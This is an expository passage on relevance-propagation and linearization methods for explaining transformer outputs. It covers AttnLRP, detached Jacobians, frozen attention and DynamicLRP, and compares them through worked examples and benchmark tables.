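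Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers. They report that it was more faithful than existing methods and took about as much computation as a single backward pass. Implementations of this kind multiply the input by a gradient computed with modified derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to find which variables influence a forecast, and averages the absolute scores over many examples. The averages no longer add up to the forecast, so a good ranking matters more than conservation in this application.

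### Where the constant goes

The constant b̃ appears in every linearization of a curved layer. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, write the Taylor expansion at any reference point x̃ in the same form, with

b̃ = f(x̃) − J·x̃ + ε.

The constant therefore contains the zero-order term and the remainder, and a method needs a rule for both. For normalization layers, some earlier methods spread the constant evenly over the inputs, while others passed relevance through unchanged, without redistributing the constant. AttnLRP omits the constant because of numerical instability observed in the earlier schemes.

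Park and colleagues compare several treatments on networks for self-driving cars that combine a camera with radar or LiDAR. Their method freezes each activation function's gate ratio and the statistics of the normalization layers. This makes the network affine, so its output splits exactly into one part for each sensor and one for the constants. In the test, they replace one sensor's input with an unrelated recording and measure how strongly that sensor's new part correlates with its old one. A low correlation is better because a sensor's part should change when its input does.

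| Constant in BatchNorm | Treatment of LayerNorm | Radar part after replacing radar | Camera part after replacing camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| divided evenly | mean and variance frozen, constant separate | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| separate | mean and variance frozen, constant separate | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| separate | mean and variance frozen, constant divided evenly | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| separate | only the variance frozen | 0.05 | 0.15 |

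Dividing the BatchNorm constant evenly gave the radar part a component that did not depend on the radar measurements. Freezing only the variance worked best with radar. With LiDAR instead, it worked best for the camera part and about as well as two of the other treatments for the LiDAR part.

The unchanged sensor's part had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 with its old value under all these treatments. This result is little evidence about the network, because the test reused the frozen factors from the original recording. The camera part is therefore the same camera input multiplied by the same numbers, and new radar data can hardly affect it. In the real network, radar data can switch on neurons that also process camera data. Park and colleagues note that the constant part contains interactions of this kind, and that an attention layer multiplies the two sensors' data together, giving terms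 that do not belong to either sensor.

### The detached Jacobian

With enough frozen factors, one can write an entire language model as a matrix for a given input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, later retitled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, did this for several families of open models. Many of these models have no biases in their linear layers. If one also freezes every nonlinear factor, the final embedding y from which the model predicts the next token is

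y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ · xᵢ,

with one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each input token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, since "detaching" is the software term for excluding a factor from the gradient. The method freezes three things:

- the divisor in each RMSNorm layer;
- the attention weights, so that only the values depend on the input;
- one branch of each gated layer, which in SwiGLU is the entire SiLU output.

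For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices reproduced the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit precision and about 10⁻³ at 16-bit precision. The larger error at lower precision suggests rounding, as expected, since the equation is an algebraic identity. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

Golden then looked for the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly. A few directions accounted for most of its effect, and many of them corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In pilot experiments, adding the effect of a matrix from the prompt "The Golden Gate" to an intermediate layer made models generate references to the bridge in unrelated sentences. This provides some evidence, which accurate reconstruction alone could not, that the matrices contain information about the topic.

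For any function with output y at a nonzero input x, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² times x gives y, regardless of how the function behaves elsewhere. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it follows the model's own layers, but it still depends on what one freezes. In the product of 2 and 3, freezing the 2 assigns all 6 to the 3, while freezing the 3 assigns all 6 to the 2. Both choices reproduce the output exactly. A gated layer involves the same choice, although both of its branches take the same embedding as input.

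In a ReLU network without biases, the matrix that reproduces the output is also the gradient, and it stays the same throughout an affine region. In a transformer, these properties separate. A single SiLU unit, x·σ(x), is enough to show it. The next table compares the frozen map calculated at x = 1, which is 0.731x, with the tangent at the same point:

| Input x | SiLU output | Frozen map | Tangent |
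|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

The frozen map gives the correct output at 1 without a constant, but its slope there is wrong. The tangent has the right slope but needs a constant of −0.197. Changing the input changes the gate and therefore the matrix, so the identity holds at one point and does not define an affine region. Golden acknowledges this and describes the model's surface as highly curved, not piecewise linear. Golden argues that the neighborhood matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. But replacing one token with another is a large step that may change every frozen factor.

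### Comparisons with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures a token's influence directly, by removing the token and checking how much the output changes. You et al. used it to compare AttnLRP with the frozen-attention method of Ali et al., which they call CP-LRP.

One objection to the equal split for products is that the scores depend on the order of the calculation, even when the function is the same. For example, x₁x₂x₃ is 24 at (2, 3, 4). If a network calculates (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and splits the other 12 equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in either order, but these scores add up to 72, so they are not a conservative decomposition.

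To test this on data, they trained a small attention network without softmax on handwritten digits, with 85% accuracy. Without softmax, one can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order and get the same output. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so scores that don't depend on the order can still disagree with the effect of removing inputs.

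They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 12 transformer layers, to classify movie reviews from SST and IMDB. They measured the correlation with leave-one-out and also removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The removal score is the difference between the two resulting curves, and higher is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Removal score, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal score, IMDB |
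|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP (frozen attention) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Freezing the attention weights more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that the longer reviews in IMDB contain more correlated words. When they froze the weights in only some layers, the largest gains came from the middle and later layers.

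They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, but the comparison does not isolate it because the two methods also treat products differently. CP-LRP sends all of a head's relevance to the values, while AttnLRP sends them half. Their explanation is that AttnLRP spreads relevance evenly when all logits are equal, but the softmax rule passes on a total of zero in that case. Any even spread comes from the values, which CP-LRP also uses.

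The removal scores also raise doubts about leave-one-out as a standard. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking scored less than half as much as either LRP method. The effect of removing words one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together, for example when a review repeats the same opinion. Masking words can also produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on, a limitation that You and colleagues mention.

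### DynamicLRP: a rule for each operation

Transformer designs change often, so writing LRP rules for every new type of layer takes a lot of work. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their software, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that deep learning libraries record to calculate gradients.

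This graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. The gradient of a + b does not depend on a or b, so the library does not store them, but an LRP rule uses them to calculate the shares. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate a and b. It then completes the postponed step.

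The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in the graphs of 15 models, which included language, image and audio transformers and Mamba, a language model with a different design. An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it, even if the rule is a poor approximation. For example, the paper uses an addition rule that divides relevance in proportion to absolute size to introduce the problem of missing values. Bach and colleagues had pointed out that such a rule conserves total relevance but hides negative contributions. This would matter in every block of a transformer, because the network adds the output of each attention and gated layer to that layer's input.

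On the question-answering dataset SQuADv2, the token with the highest relevance lay within the correct answer in 93.70% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. It lay within the model's own answer in 97.47% and 98.64% of cases, respectively. Comparing with the model's own answer is the better test of an explanation, since that answer may be wrong. But the test is easy to pass, because the model has to represent the tokens in its answer to select them.

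Lee and Millan Arias tested image classifiers by removing parts of the image in order of relevance and measuring the area between the two resulting curves, as in the removal test on BERT. On the convolutional network VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP package. On a vision transformer, it scored 1.46, compared with 1.46 for AttnLRP and 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. In the transformer test, DynamicLRP skipped softmax and passed relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention layer, so the result does not show that propagating relevance through softmax helps.

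### Frozen attention and the choice of where to look

*Playing the Network Backward* also treats the attention weights as given and states that the result explains the network conditioned on the attention pattern that occurred. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, its score for locating the relevant object was 0.711, and letting the full gradient pass through the attention block lowered it to 0.624. Freezing the weights thus has practical advantages besides conservation. But locating an object depends mostly on which image patches supply information, so ignoring how those patches were selected is unlikely to lower a method's score on this test.

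The omission matters when one token determines which other token a head reads. Suppose that a head chooses between two tokens with values of 10 and 0, and that the query of a third token produces logits of 6 and 0. The first attention weight is 0.9975, so the output is 9.98. If the third token had no preference, both logits would be 0 and the output would be 5. Its query therefore adds 4.98 to the output. The two methods divide the output as follows:

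| Method | First value | Logits | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 9.98 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 4.99 | 0.07 | 4.91 |

Freezing the attention weights conserves the output but assigns no relevance to the query. AttnLRP assigns half the relevance to the attention weight, but softmax is almost flat at this point, so nearly all of that half goes to the constant term. With logits of 1 and 0, where softmax is steeper, the query adds 2.31 to the output and the logits receive 0.98. Propagating relevance through softmax therefore helps least when the head attends most strongly to one token. Using the average slope between logits of 0 and 6 would give the correct 4.98, but this requires a baseline for the query.

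The same choice arises in research on circuits, the groups of components that produce a particular behavior in a language model. Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing method freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors. This makes the direct effect of one internal feature on another linear, so contributions to a feature can be added up without a Taylor remainder. In the example with three tokens, this method would trace the output back to the token with value 10, but explaining why the head attended to that token would require a separate analysis of the queries and keys. Relevance patching (RelP), another 2025 method, finds circuits with relevance propagation, so its results also depend on how the propagation rules treat products and softmax.
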